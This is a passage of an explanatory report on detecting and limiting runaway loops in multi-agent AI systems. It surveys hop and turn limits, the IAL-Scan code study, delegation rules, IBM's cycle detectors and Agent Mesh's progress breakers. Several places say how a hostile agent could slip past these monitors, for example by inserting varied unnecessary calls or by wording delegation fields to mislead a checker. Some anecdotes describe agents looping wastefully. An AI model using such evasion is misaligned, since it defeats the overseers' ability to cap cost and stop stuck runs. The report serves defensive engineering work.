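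Like a hop limit, a depth ceiling works poorly when each agent can start several others. With a ceiling of three and ten children per agent, one orchestrator can still have 1,110 descendants. The ceiling also misses loops that never get deeper. An orchestrator can send a draft to the same reviewer a thousand times, and the reviewer is at depth one every time.

Loops of this second sort need a cap on replies. Nous Research's *A2A (Agent-to-Agent)* describes one in Hermes, an agent that can exchange tasks with others over A2A. By default, Hermes allows five turns per conversation with another agent, and its owner can raise this to at most twenty. Five may be too few for some work. If a reviewer accepts one draft in five, as in the earlier example, a cap of five reviews would cut off 33% of healthy pairs.

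A2A leaves such limits to the runtimes. It defines two standard parameters for every request, one for the protocol version and one for optional extensions, and neither counts hops. A runtime could put a count in the request's free-form metadata field, but the recipient does not have to read it or pass it on. IETF's *AIPF* (2026), a draft proposal for agent communication, lists the lack of a standard model for delegation chains as a gap.

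Several drafts would fill part of this gap. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a verifiable record of each delegation to the access tokens that agents use to prove their permissions. A format documented by Helixar Labs numbers the hops, so a skipped number reveals a missing record. It also includes an optional maximum number of hops, after which the chain needs fresh authorisation. These proposals are mainly meant to establish who authorised what, but a runtime could use the same records to detect loops.

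### Keeping the count when an agent starts a new task

A mail server forwards the message it received with the old lines still attached. But an agent usually reads a message, thinks and writes a new one, much as Ben's responder does, so the count returns to zero at every hop unless something copies it across.

A2A makes this easy to do by accident. The receiving agent generates a new identifier for every new task, and the sender can't supply one. A message without a conversation identifier may also start a new conversation. Hermes counts turns per conversation, so two agents that leave out the identifier could stay below its cap of five indefinitely. Its limit of 60 requests a minute from each sender would slow them down but still allow 86,400 a day. A2A recommends that follow-up messages list related earlier tasks. If agents did this reliably, a runtime could reconstruct the chain.

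It is safer for the runtime to copy the count than to leave this to the model. When an agent sends a message, the runtime can set its count to one more than that of the message that prompted the current turn. A draft protocol from CapiscIO (2025) similarly carries one transaction identifier through all the hops of a job, which would let a runtime recognise a new task as part of an old chain.

The runtime also needs a rule for what qualifies as the prompt. Flux's scheduled job woke it without a new message, so a runtime that tracked only messages would have restarted the count at zero each time. To prevent this, the runtime would have to store the count with the scheduled job and with any file that one agent writes and another acts on.

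Passing on too much history causes the opposite error. A long-lived assistant may have thousands of old messages in its records. If every new message took the highest count among them, the count would keep rising, and the assistant would eventually refuse ordinary requests. Starting the count at zero for each new request from a person avoids this, provided the runtime can verify that the request came from a person.

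When messages pass between companies, every runtime on the path has to pass the count on. If A and C run at one company and B runs at another whose runtime discards the count, the count starts over each time a message passes through B. A's runtime could still catch the loop by keeping its own record of recent requests, as Ana's responder does when it records that it has already written to Ben.

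## Agent programs checked before they run: finding loops without an effective limit

A hop count or a turn limit works only if a developer has set it and it covers the part of the program that repeats. Both conditions are often visible in the source code, so a tool can check them before anyone starts the agents. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) present such a tool, IAL-Scan, in *When Agents Do Not Stop*. They ran it on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub and confirmed 68 loops with no effective limit.

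### A loop that only the model can end

IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop", a failure in which a feedback path "repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective stopping bound". A feedback path is a series of steps that returns to its starting point, for instance from a model to a tool and back to the model. Costly actions include calls to models, tools and other agents. A state-growing action adds something the next round must process, such as another message in the conversation. The definition is based on what the code permits, so a program can contain such a loop and still finish correctly each time it runs, even over a long period.

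One of the 68 loops is in the open-source project Bisheng, in code that sends requests to models from the company Moonshot. It works like this:

1. The code sends the conversation to the model.
2. It reads a label that gives the reason why the model's reply ended.
3. If the model has asked for a web search, the code adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
4. If the label is "tool_calls", meaning that the model wants a tool, the code goes back to step 1.

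The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, which it will normally do after a few searches. Nothing else can end it, because the code doesn't limit the number of rounds or the running time. Each round also adds to the input of the next call, making that call more expensive. If every round adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call has 100,000 input tokens, and the first hundred calls have about five million in total.

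The code's "break" command exits only the inner loop, which goes through the requested tools. If the model's first request is for a tool other than web search, the inner loop ends without adding anything to the conversation, and the outer loop sends the model the same conversation again.

### From source code to a report

IAL-Scan first reads the project's Python files and records the functions and agents, the conditions that control repetition, the calls to models and tools, the changes to stored data, and any limits and exits. Some connections do not appear in the code as ordinary calls. For example, a developer may register a tool in one file and let the agent framework call it later. IAL-Scan fills in these missing connections using built-in descriptions of how eight common frameworks behave.

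IAL-Scan then builds a dependence graph, whose arrows show which step can lead to which. In Bisheng, arrows run from the outer loop to the model call, then to the step that adds messages, and back to the loop. IAL-Scan also records the exits but leaves them out when searching for repetition.

IAL-Scan searches for strongly connected components, which are groups of points where each point has a path to every other. Every possible loop lies inside one of these groups. Unlike a knot in a wait-for graph, a group may have arrows leading out of it. IAL-Scan keeps a group only if the agent can reach it from its starting point and the group contains a costly or state-growing action. It discards familiar harmless loops, such as reading a long list page by page.

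Next, IAL-Scan checks whether a limit covers the repeated path. Suppose an evaluating agent sends a text back to a writing agent until the text is good enough, and the writing agent may take ten turns per draft. That limit restricts the work on each draft but not the number of drafts, so it doesn't count. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count either, so Bisheng's loop remains on the list. A language model, GPT-5.5, then reads the relevant code for doubtful candidates and can remove them, but it cannot add any.

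### What it found in 6,549 projects

The search produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model reduced them to 74 reports. Two researchers reviewed these independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms all had a working limit that was hard to trace, such as a counter outside the loop or a framework's default setting.

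Fourteen of the loops were conversations among several agents with no limit on turns. The writer and the reviewer would belong in this group if only the reviewer's acceptance could end their exchange. Another 17 were retries without a limit, and 16 were repeated tool calls like those in Bisheng. When the model returns an empty reply, one assistant published by NVIDIA adds a request for "a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again, until it gets a reply that isn't empty.

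Hou and colleagues confirmed by reading the code that 47 projects contain loops that could run away, but their figures don't measure how often this happens. Someone who can only send the agent ordinary input, such as a document or a bug report, might be able to trigger such a loop by causing a tool to fail repeatedly or the model to keep searching. That person cannot hide the loop from IAL-Scan, because it examines the code before the agent receives any input.

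To measure what each part contributes, the researchers switched off one at a time and repeated the analysis on the 264 projects.

| Version | Candidates | Reports | Confirmed loops found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 340 | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| No framework descriptions | 910 | 276 | 61 | 215 |
| No filter for costly or growing actions | 1,453 | 87 | 62 | 25 |
| No check of limits | 365 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
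| No filter for harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 | 41 |
| No language model | 340 | 340 | 68 | 272 |

The check of limits is the central idea, but it removed only 25 candidates. The test probably understates the check's value because it covered only projects in which the complete version had found at least one candidate. This excluded projects whose loops all had working limits, and most of the candidates that the check removes may be in those projects.

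The language model matters much more in this test, because without it four out of five reports are false. It is also the least stable part. In three runs on the same candidates, IAL-Scan found 68, 64 and 60 confirmed loops. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, it kept nearly twice as many candidates but found only 41 of the confirmed loops.

A general coding agent could in principle do the whole job. OpenAI's Codex, also running on GPT-5.5, found 50 of the 68 loops and raised 140 alerts. It used about 34 times as many tokens as IAL-Scan, and in 75 projects it hit an error or the three-minute limit. With more time it would probably have found more loops. The comparison also favours IAL-Scan because all 68 loops come from IAL-Scan's own confirmed reports, so it could not have missed any.

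### Loops that the check misses

The recall of IAL-Scan, the share of all real loops that it finds, is unknown because there is no complete list of the loops in the 6,549 projects. Hou and colleagues checked 239 further places that Codex or a simpler use of GPT-5.5 had flagged, and found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. IAL-Scan therefore found 68 of 75 known loops, or 91%. But this check covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan already had a candidate, not the other 6,285. The researchers also count as false the 266 candidates that the language model removed, although they seem to have reviewed by hand only the 74 that it kept.

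Hou and colleagues' definition excludes loops that are visible only in the meaning of what agents write. A program that allows the writer and the reviewer 1,000 rounds passes the check, even if they do nothing useful in any round. The relay between Ash and Flux began with an instruction that someone sent while the assistants were running, so no analysis of their source code could have found that instruction.

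Loops can also arise between two programs that each work correctly alone, such as two automatic e-mail responders that keep replying to each other. The loop exists only when the two are connected, so a tool that analyzes only one company's code cannot find it.

### The limits that frameworks offer

Most agent frameworks come with limits, but they count different things:

- Turns: in OpenAI's kit for building agents, a run that exceeds its turn limit ends with an error, as OpenAI's *Running agents* explains. The default is 10, according to a copy of the kit's reference on the documentation site Tessl. The framework Koog allows 50 iterations (Koog's *maxAgentIterations* gives endless loops as the reason), while Strands Agents' *strands.types.agent* describes caps on turns and tokens that apply only if a developer sets them.
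- Steps through a workflow: LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, stops after 25 by default, the value given in LangChain's *recursion_limit*.
- Transfers and depth: Inkeep's *Configure Runtime Limits* gives a default of 10 transfers between sub-agents. Bubble, a platform for building apps without code, lets workflows start other workflows to a depth of 10.
- Time and retries: developers usually choose these values themselves. OpenAI's kit, for example, can end a tool call that exceeds a time-out the developer has configured.
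- Money: LangChain's coding agent warns the user once when the estimated cost of a conversation passes $50, but LangChain describes only a warning, not a stop.

A limit set in the code does not always take effect. In the forum question *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf describes setting LangGraph's limit to 100, which worked on the developer's own computer, but the same program still stopped at 25 on LangChain's servers. Running without the intended limit is more dangerous. Bernstein, a small open-source project that runs coding agents, passes a turn limit to whichever agent it starts. According to Bernstein's *MAX TURNS*, if the connecting software doesn't support the limit, the task runs without it and a warning appears in the log. A tool that read only the number in the code would wrongly report that the limit covered the run.

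A limit may also count something other than what costs money. TanStack's *maxIterations* limit counts the model's turns, and one turn can produce many tool calls at once.

### Three limits of ten

Turn limits multiply when agents call other agents. Suppose an orchestrator may take ten turns and calls a sub-agent in each. Every sub-agent may take ten turns and call a helper in each, and every helper may take ten turns. Each agent stays within its limit, but the helpers can make 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 model calls, and the whole team 1,110. At four cents a call, this costs about $44. If the calls run one after another and take a minute each, the job takes 18.5 hours.

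Small changes to a team's settings can greatly increase the number of possible calls. If the orchestrator and the sub-agents can each call three agents per turn, the helpers can make 9,000 calls. If the limit at each level is 25 instead of ten, they can make 15,625. Allowing three attempts at each call would triple either figure. A limit on depth wouldn't help, because the team has only three levels in every case.

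An overseer who wants at most 200 calls should therefore set one budget for the whole team. The runtime could give the orchestrator 200 calls, of which it might pass 50 to a sub-agent and get back whatever the sub-agent doesn't use. The total never exceeds 200, just as the weights in Huang's termination algorithm always add up to one. Hou and colleagues similarly recommend that frameworks carry budgets along the whole feedback path. In Strands Agents, by contrast, the count toward a cap restarts with every call to an agent, so an orchestrator that calls the same agent twenty times gives it twenty new budgets.

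### When a simple ceiling is enough

A fixed ceiling on the whole run has advantages that more sophisticated detectors lack. It needs no definition of progress, no access to what the agents write and no consistent snapshot. Because the runtime keeps the count, neither an agent nor someone who has manipulated it can get around the limit. The overseer also knows the largest possible loss before the run begins. All 68 loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed lacked a strong limit, and many developers could have added one by setting a single parameter.

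False alarms can also be rare if healthy runs are short. If the reviewer accepts each draft with a probability of 0.2, as before, a healthy pair needs five rounds on average, and a limit of thirty rounds cuts off only 0.12% of healthy pairs. If 5% of all pairs are stuck and each wastes thirty rounds, the average waste is 1.5 rounds per pair across the workload. A better detector could save at most those 1.5 rounds, and it would use compute to run and raise false alarms of its own.

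The argument weakens as useful work gets longer. Until March 2026, Cloudflare's service for multi-step programs allowed 1,024 steps per run. It now allows 10,000 by default and up to 25,000 on request, to support "more complex, long-running executions", according to the company's *Workflows step limit increased to 25,000 steps per instance* (2026). Inkeep advises developers to raise its limits for coding agents that run for hours. LangChain's coding agent rejects any limit below 25 because a lower one would break valid runs, according to *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*.

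A run that reaches LangGraph's limit may contain an endless cycle, but LangChain warns that complex workflows can also reach it naturally, and shows how to raise it to 1,000. If a developer did this at all three levels of the team above, the helpers could make a billion calls. A limit high enough for the longest useful run may be too high to protect against a stuck one, especially if most runs are short.

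A false alarm also does harm if stopping the run loses its work. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a question on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports being unable to retrieve the last tool result after the limit ended a run. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi reports the same problem with LangChain and wants to stop the agent just before the limit to save its partial answer. OpenAI lets developers replace the error with a prepared reply, but a message that the agent couldn't finish does not recover the work. Strands Agents checks its caps only between turns, so tools the agent has already called can finish and the conversation can resume later. A false alarm then only delays the work.

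### Delegation that has to shrink

Some designs guarantee termination without a fixed limit because each step leaves less to do. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) apply this idea in *LCM* to delegation in their coding agent, Volt. They want to prent an endless chain in which each agent passes its whole task to a sub-agent and no agent does the work.

In Volt, a sub-agent that wants to start another must fill in two fields, one for the work it hands over and one for the work it keeps. If it cannot name any work it is keeping, the runtime rejects the request with an instruction to do the work itself. Every agent in the chain therefore has strictly less to do than the one before. Ehrlich and Blackman conclude that the chain must end and that Volt needs no limit on depth.

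This is correct for work that comes in countable units. If the first agent has forty files to check and each agent must keep at least one, the chain can contain at most forty agents. The proof needs a smallest unit as well as the "strictly less" condition, because a quantity that halves at every step keeps getting smaller but never reaches zero.

A description in prose has no such unit. Suppose a sub-agent has to write half a chapter. It delegates "write the half-chapter" and keeps "check the result", and each agent after it does the same. Every agent has filled in both fields truthfully and technically kept some work, but none of them writes anything. Ehrlich and Blackman do not explain how the runtime would recognise this. If it only checks that the second field contains text, the chain can continue forever. A second language model could compare the two descriptions with the original task,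 but it might misjudge them, and a hostile agent could word them to mislead it.

Ordinary software could enforce the rule if the runtime kept the task as a list of items. Each agent would have to hand over some but not all of its items, which the runtime could check without interpreting any text. But someone would have to write the list in advance, and agents could not add to it. This is a serious limitation because language-model agents are useful largely for discovering what a task requires as they work. A shrinking budget is easier to apply because every sub-agent can receive fewer calls than its parent has left, whatever the work is.

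The rule in Volt also has exceptions for the first agent, for agents that can only read, and for tasks that an agent starts in parallel. One of Volt's tools starts a separate agent for every item in a list, and those agents can use the same tool again. An agent could use it to pass on its whole task as a list with one item. Ehrlich and Blackman report that this nesting has caused no endless recursion in their use, probably because each level received smaller pieces. They also saw no runaway delegation in their tests, but they did not test Volt without the rule, and the test tasks involved extracting and counting information in long texts. Open-ended projects would give agents more opportunity to pass work on.

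### Disputes that have to end

Counters avoid the problem of interpretation. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) uses them in a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. An agent proposes an entry, others review it, and the entry becomes active or the protocol retracts it. Agents can dispute an active entry, which leads to a new decision, and can resubmit a retracted one with new evidence. Without limits, an entry could repeat these two cycles forever.

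The protocol therefore counts the disputes and resubmissions of each entry and refuses any beyond a maximum. It also sets a time limit for every review and dispute. Johnson gives the longest possible path as

L = (*r* + 1) × (*t*_review + *d* × (*t*_dispute + *t*_review) + *t*_max),

where *r* is the maximum number of resubmissions and *d* the maximum number of disputes. Johnson does not define the last term, *t*_max, which may stand for one further waiting period.

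Suppose the protocol allows two resubmissions and three disputes, with six hours for a review, 24 for a dispute and 24 for the formula's last term. One submission then takes at most 6 + 3 × (24 + 6) + 24 = 120 hours. Two resubmissions allow three rounds in total, so the longest path is 360 hours, or 15 days. The formula allows three new disputes in each round, or nine in total.

The formula counts only hours spent in the procedure. It leaves out the time an entry stays active before anyone disputes it, which can be a year, and the compulsory wait before a resubmission. The counters guarantee that the number of disputes is finite.

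In this protocol, a separate program changes the state of each entry and keeps the counts, so no agent can get an extra dispute by describing it differently. An agent could still submit the same claim as a new entry, with its counts at zero. The protocol rejects new entries that resemble existing ones too closely, but a rewritten claim might pass.

Johnson tested parts of the protocol in a simulation with 100 agents. The agents filed too few disputes to reach the limits, so the results cannot show which limits would suit real work. A low maximum is risky because an entry that reaches it keeps its current state until an administrator intervenes. Someone could protect a false entry by using up its three disputes on weak objections. The protocol makes this harder by allowing only agents with a good record to file disputes and by lowering an agent's reputation when its dispute fails.

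## A stock-market assistant's 1,575 runs: telling useless repetition from useful repetition

A fixed ceiling treats a run that needs ten more rounds the same as one that has been stuck for the last ten. To separate the two, a detector has to examine what the agents repeat. George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, tested four such detectors at IBM Research on an assistant that answers questions about the stock market. The best found 86% of the useless loops and raised false alarms on about 2% of the healthy runs. But where such loops are rare, even a 2% false-alarm rate would make most alarms false.

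### The runs and their labels

The assistant has three agents, built with LangGraph. A supervisor takes the user's question and can pass work to a search agent, which searches the internet, or a stock agent, which uses data from Yahoo Finance. The researchers wrote 525 questions of six kinds, including share prices, comparisons between companies and forecasts. They ran each question under three sets of standing instructions, labelled poor, good and strict, for a total of 1,575 runs.

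The researchers labelled each run in two stages. First they looked for errors, and called a run an error cycle if it had ended because it reached LangGraph's step limit. Then they read through the runs without errors, and called a run a silent cycle if the assistant kept repeating an action that only regenerated information it already had. These two groups make up the 57 "bad cycles", 3.6% of all runs. The other 1,518 count as healthy here, although some failed for other reasons or contained a redundant step.

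An overseer already knows about the error cycles, because the limit ended them. All four detectors examine finished runs, so they add information only about the silent cycles. George and colleagues do not report how many of the 57 were silent.

The share of bad runs also depends heavily on the definition of a cycle. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of the same assistant, counted a cycle whenever any agent or tool ran more than once. By this rule, 1,484 of 4,725 runs (31%) contained a cycle. (The paper gives the total as 4,275, but its two classes add up to 4,725, which is also the number of combinations of questions, instructions and models.) The companion study used three language models, which may account for part of the difference. But comparing two companies takes two price lookups, so the stricter rule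 counts a correct run as faulty.

Pathak and colleagues trained a classifier on their labels, and it separated normal from faulty runs with 98% accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds, because its inputs included the total number of steps and the number of different steps. If the total is larger, at least one step was repeated, which is how the researchers had defined a cycle.

### Counting repeated calls

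The simplest of the four detectors counts how often one step directly calls another, for example how often the stock agent calls the price tool. Let *w*(*e*) be the count for one such pair *e*, μ the mean of all the counts in the run, and σ their standard deviation. The detector raises an alarm if any pair satisfies

*w*(*e*) > μ + *m*σ,

where *m* is a number that the overseer chooses. At the best setting, *m* = 1.4, it found only 25 of the 57 bad cycles and raised 525 false alarms. At *m* = 1.2 it missed only one bad cycle, but flagged 1,179 healthy runs, more than three quarters of them.

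The formula explains much of this. Suppose a run contains five kinds of call, four made once and one made twice. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the threshold is 1.76 and the repeat call sets off the alarm. Now suppose the assistant is caught in a loop and makes all five calls a hundred times each. The standard deviation is zero and no count exceeds the mean, so there is no alarm. Because the threshold is calculated from the run's own call counts, the detector responds to even slight repetition if it is uneven, and can miss a loop that repeats every call equally.

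The second detector uses the order of calls. It sorts all calls by time and counts how often each sequence of three or more consecutive calls occurs. The threshold is again μ + *k*σ, but μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of the sequence counts. With *k* = 0.5, this detector found 50 of the 57 bad cycles and raised about 114 false alarms.

The detector still flags a comparison of two companies as useless repetition. If the assistant goes from the supervisor to the stock agent to the price tool for each company, that sequence of three calls occurs twice and every other sequence occurs once. The mean count is 1.11 and the threshold is 1.27, so the repeated sequence's count of 2 triggers an alarm.

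### Comparing what the calls returned

The third detector ignores the pattern of calls and compares their outputs. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, converts each output into a vector **v**. The similarity of two outputs is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(**v**₁, **v**₂) = (**v**₁ · **v**₂) / (|**v**₁| |**v**₂|).

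The value is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. To save computation, the detector compares only the outputs of siblings, meaning steps with the same caller, and raises an alarm if any two are more similar than a set threshold. Forty outputs form 780 pairs, but if they come from eight groups of five siblings, the detector compares only 80.

With a threshold of 0.85, this detector found 52 of the 57 bad cycles, more than any other detector at its chosen setting. It also flagged 267 healthy runs. George and colleagues attribute these false alarms mainly to the stock agent's tool for daily prices, which returns long tables of numbers. The tables for two companies could score as highly similar even when their prices had moved quite differently.

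For example, suppose an embedding had only three dimensions, and the first reflected everything the two tables share, such as dates, column names and layout. The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have no overlap in the other two dimensions, which reflect the individual companies, but their cosine similarity is still 9/10, above the threshold.

Embedding models are also poor at representing numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 of them questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, and two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% and 5%. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question in 54% of cases on average, where guessing would give 50%. For figures with two decimal places, the usual form of a share price, the average was 51%. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that in 19 of 24 models, the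 similarity of two numbers depended more on how they were written than on their values, so 199 could be closer to 999 than to 200.

For tables, the runtime could do better by checking the request. A call for another company's prices is new work, while a second call for the same company and dates is probably a repeat. But even an identical request can be useful if the answer may have changed, as with a live share price or Ash's checks for changed files.

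### Requiring both signs

The hybrid detector first looks for repeated call sequences. It compares outputs only if it finds one, and raises an alarm if the outputs are also similar. The table gives each detector's result at its best setting. Precision is the share of alarms that were right, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Detector | Bad cycles found (of 57) | False alarms (of 1,518) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
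|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call counts | 25 | 525 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Call sequences | 50 | about 114 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Similar outputs | 52 | 267 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Hybrid | 49 | about 30 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The hybrid's score of 0.72 is more fairly compared with the 0.45 that call sequences reached. The paper's abstract compares it with a "structural" method that scored 0.08, but that method used call counts, and call sequences are just as structural. Checking outputs removed about 84 of the 114 false alarms and caused only one bad cycle to be missed.

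All the detectors except the first also have high accuracy, and the hybrid's is 98%. But accuracy is of little use here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 96% of the runs correctly.

If the two tests' errors were independent, about 20 healthy runs would have failed both. About 30 did, partly because the hybrid used a slightly lower similarity threshold of 0.83. Comparisons between companies probably also contributed, since they can produce both a repeated sequence and two similar tables.

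Requiring both signs makes the detector easier to evade. A hostile agent need only defeat one test, for instance by inserting an unnecessary call at a different point in each round so that no sequence repeats. The detector also needs a record of every call, with its caller and full output. If the stock agent belonged to another company, the supervisor's runtime would have only the requests sent to that agent and its replies.

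### What a false-alarm rate of 2% means

About 30 false alarms among 1,518 healthy runs is a rate of 2%. To find out how many alarms would be right in another workload, let π be the share of bad runs, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

The next table applies the hybrid's recall and false-alarm rate to 10,000 runs.

| Share of bad runs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
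|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 860 | 178 | 83% |
| 3.6% (as in the test) | 310 | 191 | 62% |
| 0.5% | 43 | 197 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 197 | 4% |

If only 0.5% of runs were bad, fewer than one in five of the same detector's alarms would be right. For half of them to be right, it could flag no more than about one healthy run in 230, compared with the one in 51 it flagged in the test.

The same calculation applies to other detectors. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built a detector for failures of any kind and set it to flag 10% of successful runs. They calculate that 25% of its alarms would be right if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed. They recommend using such detectors to decide which runs a person should review first.

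The hybrid's rates would probably be worse on new data, because George and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same runs they used to measure the results. They call their detectors unsupervised because the detectors run without labelled examples, but finding the best thresholds required the labels. The rates are also uncertain because there were only 57 bad cycles. Even if we ignore the choice of thresholds and treat the runs as independent, which they aren't fully because each question occurs three times, the 95% intervals are 75% to 93% for recall and 51% to 72% for precision.

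Longer runs would raise the false-alarm rate further, because a single pair of similar outputs is enough to fail the similarity test. If each pair in a healthy run independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a run with ten pairs fails the test about 10% of the time, and a run with a hundred pairs fails about 63% of the time. A threshold that suits short questions about shares may therefore be useless for an agent that works all day.

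### How common useless repetition is

These calculations need a realistic share of bad runs, which is hard to find. The most widely used figures on repetition come from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They sorted the failures of seven multi-agent systems into a taxonomy of 14 types, based on a close reading of about 150 runs. A language model then applied the taxonomy to 1,642 runs. Two of the types concern loops:

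- Step repetition, the unnecessary repeating of steps already completed, made up 15.7% of the failures and was the most common type.
- Unawareness of termination conditions, where agents do not recognise that they should stop, made up 12.4%.

The percentages for all 14 types add up to 100, so they are shares of the recorded failures, not of the runs. The 15.7% for loops therefore shouldn't be used as π in the formula above. The percentages also describe an earlier generation of systems, which used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some, such as OpenManus, were much more prone to repetition than others.

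More recent work at IBM suggests that repetition is common even in successful runs. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) applied the same taxonomy to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. With Gemini 3 Flash, step repetition occurred in 59% of successful runs and 71% of failed ones. Incorrect verification, where an agent wrongly confirms a result, separated the two groups far better, occurring in 14% of successful runs and 66% of failed ones.

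But Jha and colleagues also found that the vast majority of repeated tool calls were useless. The agents mostly repeated failed calls without correcting them. Fetching the same data again could in principle help an agent with a new hypothesis, but the researchers found no case of this. A run can therefore succeed and still contain a useless loop, so a detector's alarm isn't false just because the task was completed.

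Many failures also involve no repetition. Naagarajan and Streif rebuilt the hybrid detector and tested it on 660 runs by customer-service agents, 596 of which had failed. Its test for repeated calls found some repetition in 27% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones. If 5% of runs fail, finding repetition at these rates raises a run's probability of failure only to about 9%. The whole detector ranked a random failed run above a random successful one 67% of the time, compared with 72% for counting steps, a difference within the margin of error. Most of these agents had failed by giving up early, so the test measured how well the hybrid detects failures and provides little evidence of how well it detects loops.

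Step repetition may also depend on how a team is organised. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that it requires a shared process and does not arise when each agent keeps its own context. That may be true of step repetition as Cemri and colleagues defined it, but Ash and Flux kept each other busy even though they had separate contexts.

### 10,000 agents for 88 hours

The size of a run may be no better a sign of waste than repetition, because a very large run can be useful. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down and produce infinite speeds. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof in 88 hours, using 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output.

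That is more than two million times the 60,000 tokens first reported for the relay between Ash and Flux, which produced nothing its owner had asked for. Willison, a software developer, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public rates for GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes work alone would have cost $6.5 million at those rates. Almost any limit meant to catch a runaway loop would have stopped that work.

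Similarity would have been no better as a guide. A detector that compared all 2.7 million messages with each other would have to check about 3.6 trillion pairs. Even if only one pair in a million were too similar, it would find 3.6 million matches, all from agents working on the same problem.

The proof doesn't show that all 10,000 agents contributed, and some of their work may well have been repetition. An overseer who accepted only a finished proof as progress would have seen none for 88 hours. OpenAI's staff relied on intermediate results. They used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed these on to the others, including the group that found the proof.

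## Alarms during a run: measuring progress and choosing when to step in

The detectors tested on the stock-market assistant examined finished runs. An alarm during a run can save the rest of the budget and sometimes the task, but it has to work from an incomplete record, and the overseer must then decide how to respond. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) describes both problems on a platform in everyday use, where an orchestrator delegates parts of a software project to agents that write, test and repair the code. The study covers 147 recorded incidents.

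### Fifty-four successful calls

One of the platform's agents, whose job was to verify the work of others, made the same tool call with the same content 54 times in eleven minutes. It stopped only because a person noticed and ended the run. The platform had several guards of a kind common in web services, which cut off a component when too many of its requests fail, but they didn't trigger because all 54 calls succeeded. The step limit didn't help either, because the platform set it according to the size of the job, and a large job allowed many wasted steps.

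The platform now has breakers that respond to a lack of progress, at five levels:

- Tool calls: four identical calls trip the breaker.
- Session: so do four turns in which the agent neither learns nor changes anything.
- Failure: the same evidence of failure may recur only a limited number of times.
- Component: each part of the project has its own stop, which takes effect in stages.
- Run: a final limit covers the whole job.

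The 54 calls came about 12 seconds apart, so the first breaker would have ended the loop in under a minute.

The limit on attempts per component prevents a component that keeps failing in new ways from using up the budget, while the limit on repeats of the same failure prevents one recurring failure from taking the attempts that other repairs need.

### A progress signal that could not change

Within a session, the platform measures progress by content. When an agent reads a file, it also receives a digest, a short code computed from the contents. Reading the file again counts as progress if the digest has changed. An earlier rule used the file's location instead, so it penalised agents that edited a file and then reread it to check their work.

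Repairs take several rounds, and here the platform compared a fingerprint of the evidence from each failed attempt. For one class of failures, the fingerprint contained only the name of the failed check, which stayed the same however many defects the agent had fixed. The detector therefore marked every such repair as stalled in the third round. One run had completed all six of its components but ended with three. In the component that failed first, the agent had progressed from a crash before any test could run to five failing tests, and then to two, both caused by one missing entry in a data structure.

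Shaikh and colleagues fixed this by discarding evidence that consists only of such constant names. They also suggest measuring a breaker's "discriminating power", the share of its decisions based on evidence that could have changed. Before the fix, that share was zero for four of the platform's repair methods. An overseer can similarly check whether any progress signal behaves differently on improving and stuck runs.

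Shaikh and colleagues tested their fix in this way. With the fix removed, the platform marked a replay of an improving repair as stalled in the third round. With a related change removed, a replay of a stuck repair never stopped. The replays show that the changes handle the cases that prompted them, but not how much the changes help overall. The team ran no controlled comparison, and the platform was changing for other reasons at the same time. The platform also recorded stalls, exhausted budgets and harmless duplicate requests as the same outcome, so the team could not calculate the breakers' precision or recall.

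One fully recorded job took almost five hours and produced 23 stall verdicts, but ended with all 21 required checks passing. Stopping the whole job at the first verdict would have prevented that result.

### When the check is at fault

In twelve incidents, the platform's own checks rejected correct work. In one, a final test called a service without the required login details. The service correctly rejected the call, but the platform treated the rejection as a fault and sent the service back for repair six times in about an hour. The evidence was identical each time, as in a typical loop, but no change to the service could have satisfied the test. In another incident, an agent used 107 turns without an accepted change because a rule prevented it from reading the file that contained the defect.

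A stall alarm would be correct in such cases, but replacing the agent would not fix the cause. At startup, the platform now runs 13 of its checks on examples of correct work, which takes about 36 milliseconds, and stops if any check rejects one. An overseer who finds identical evidence round after round should examine the check as well as the agent.

### Adding up small signs of trouble

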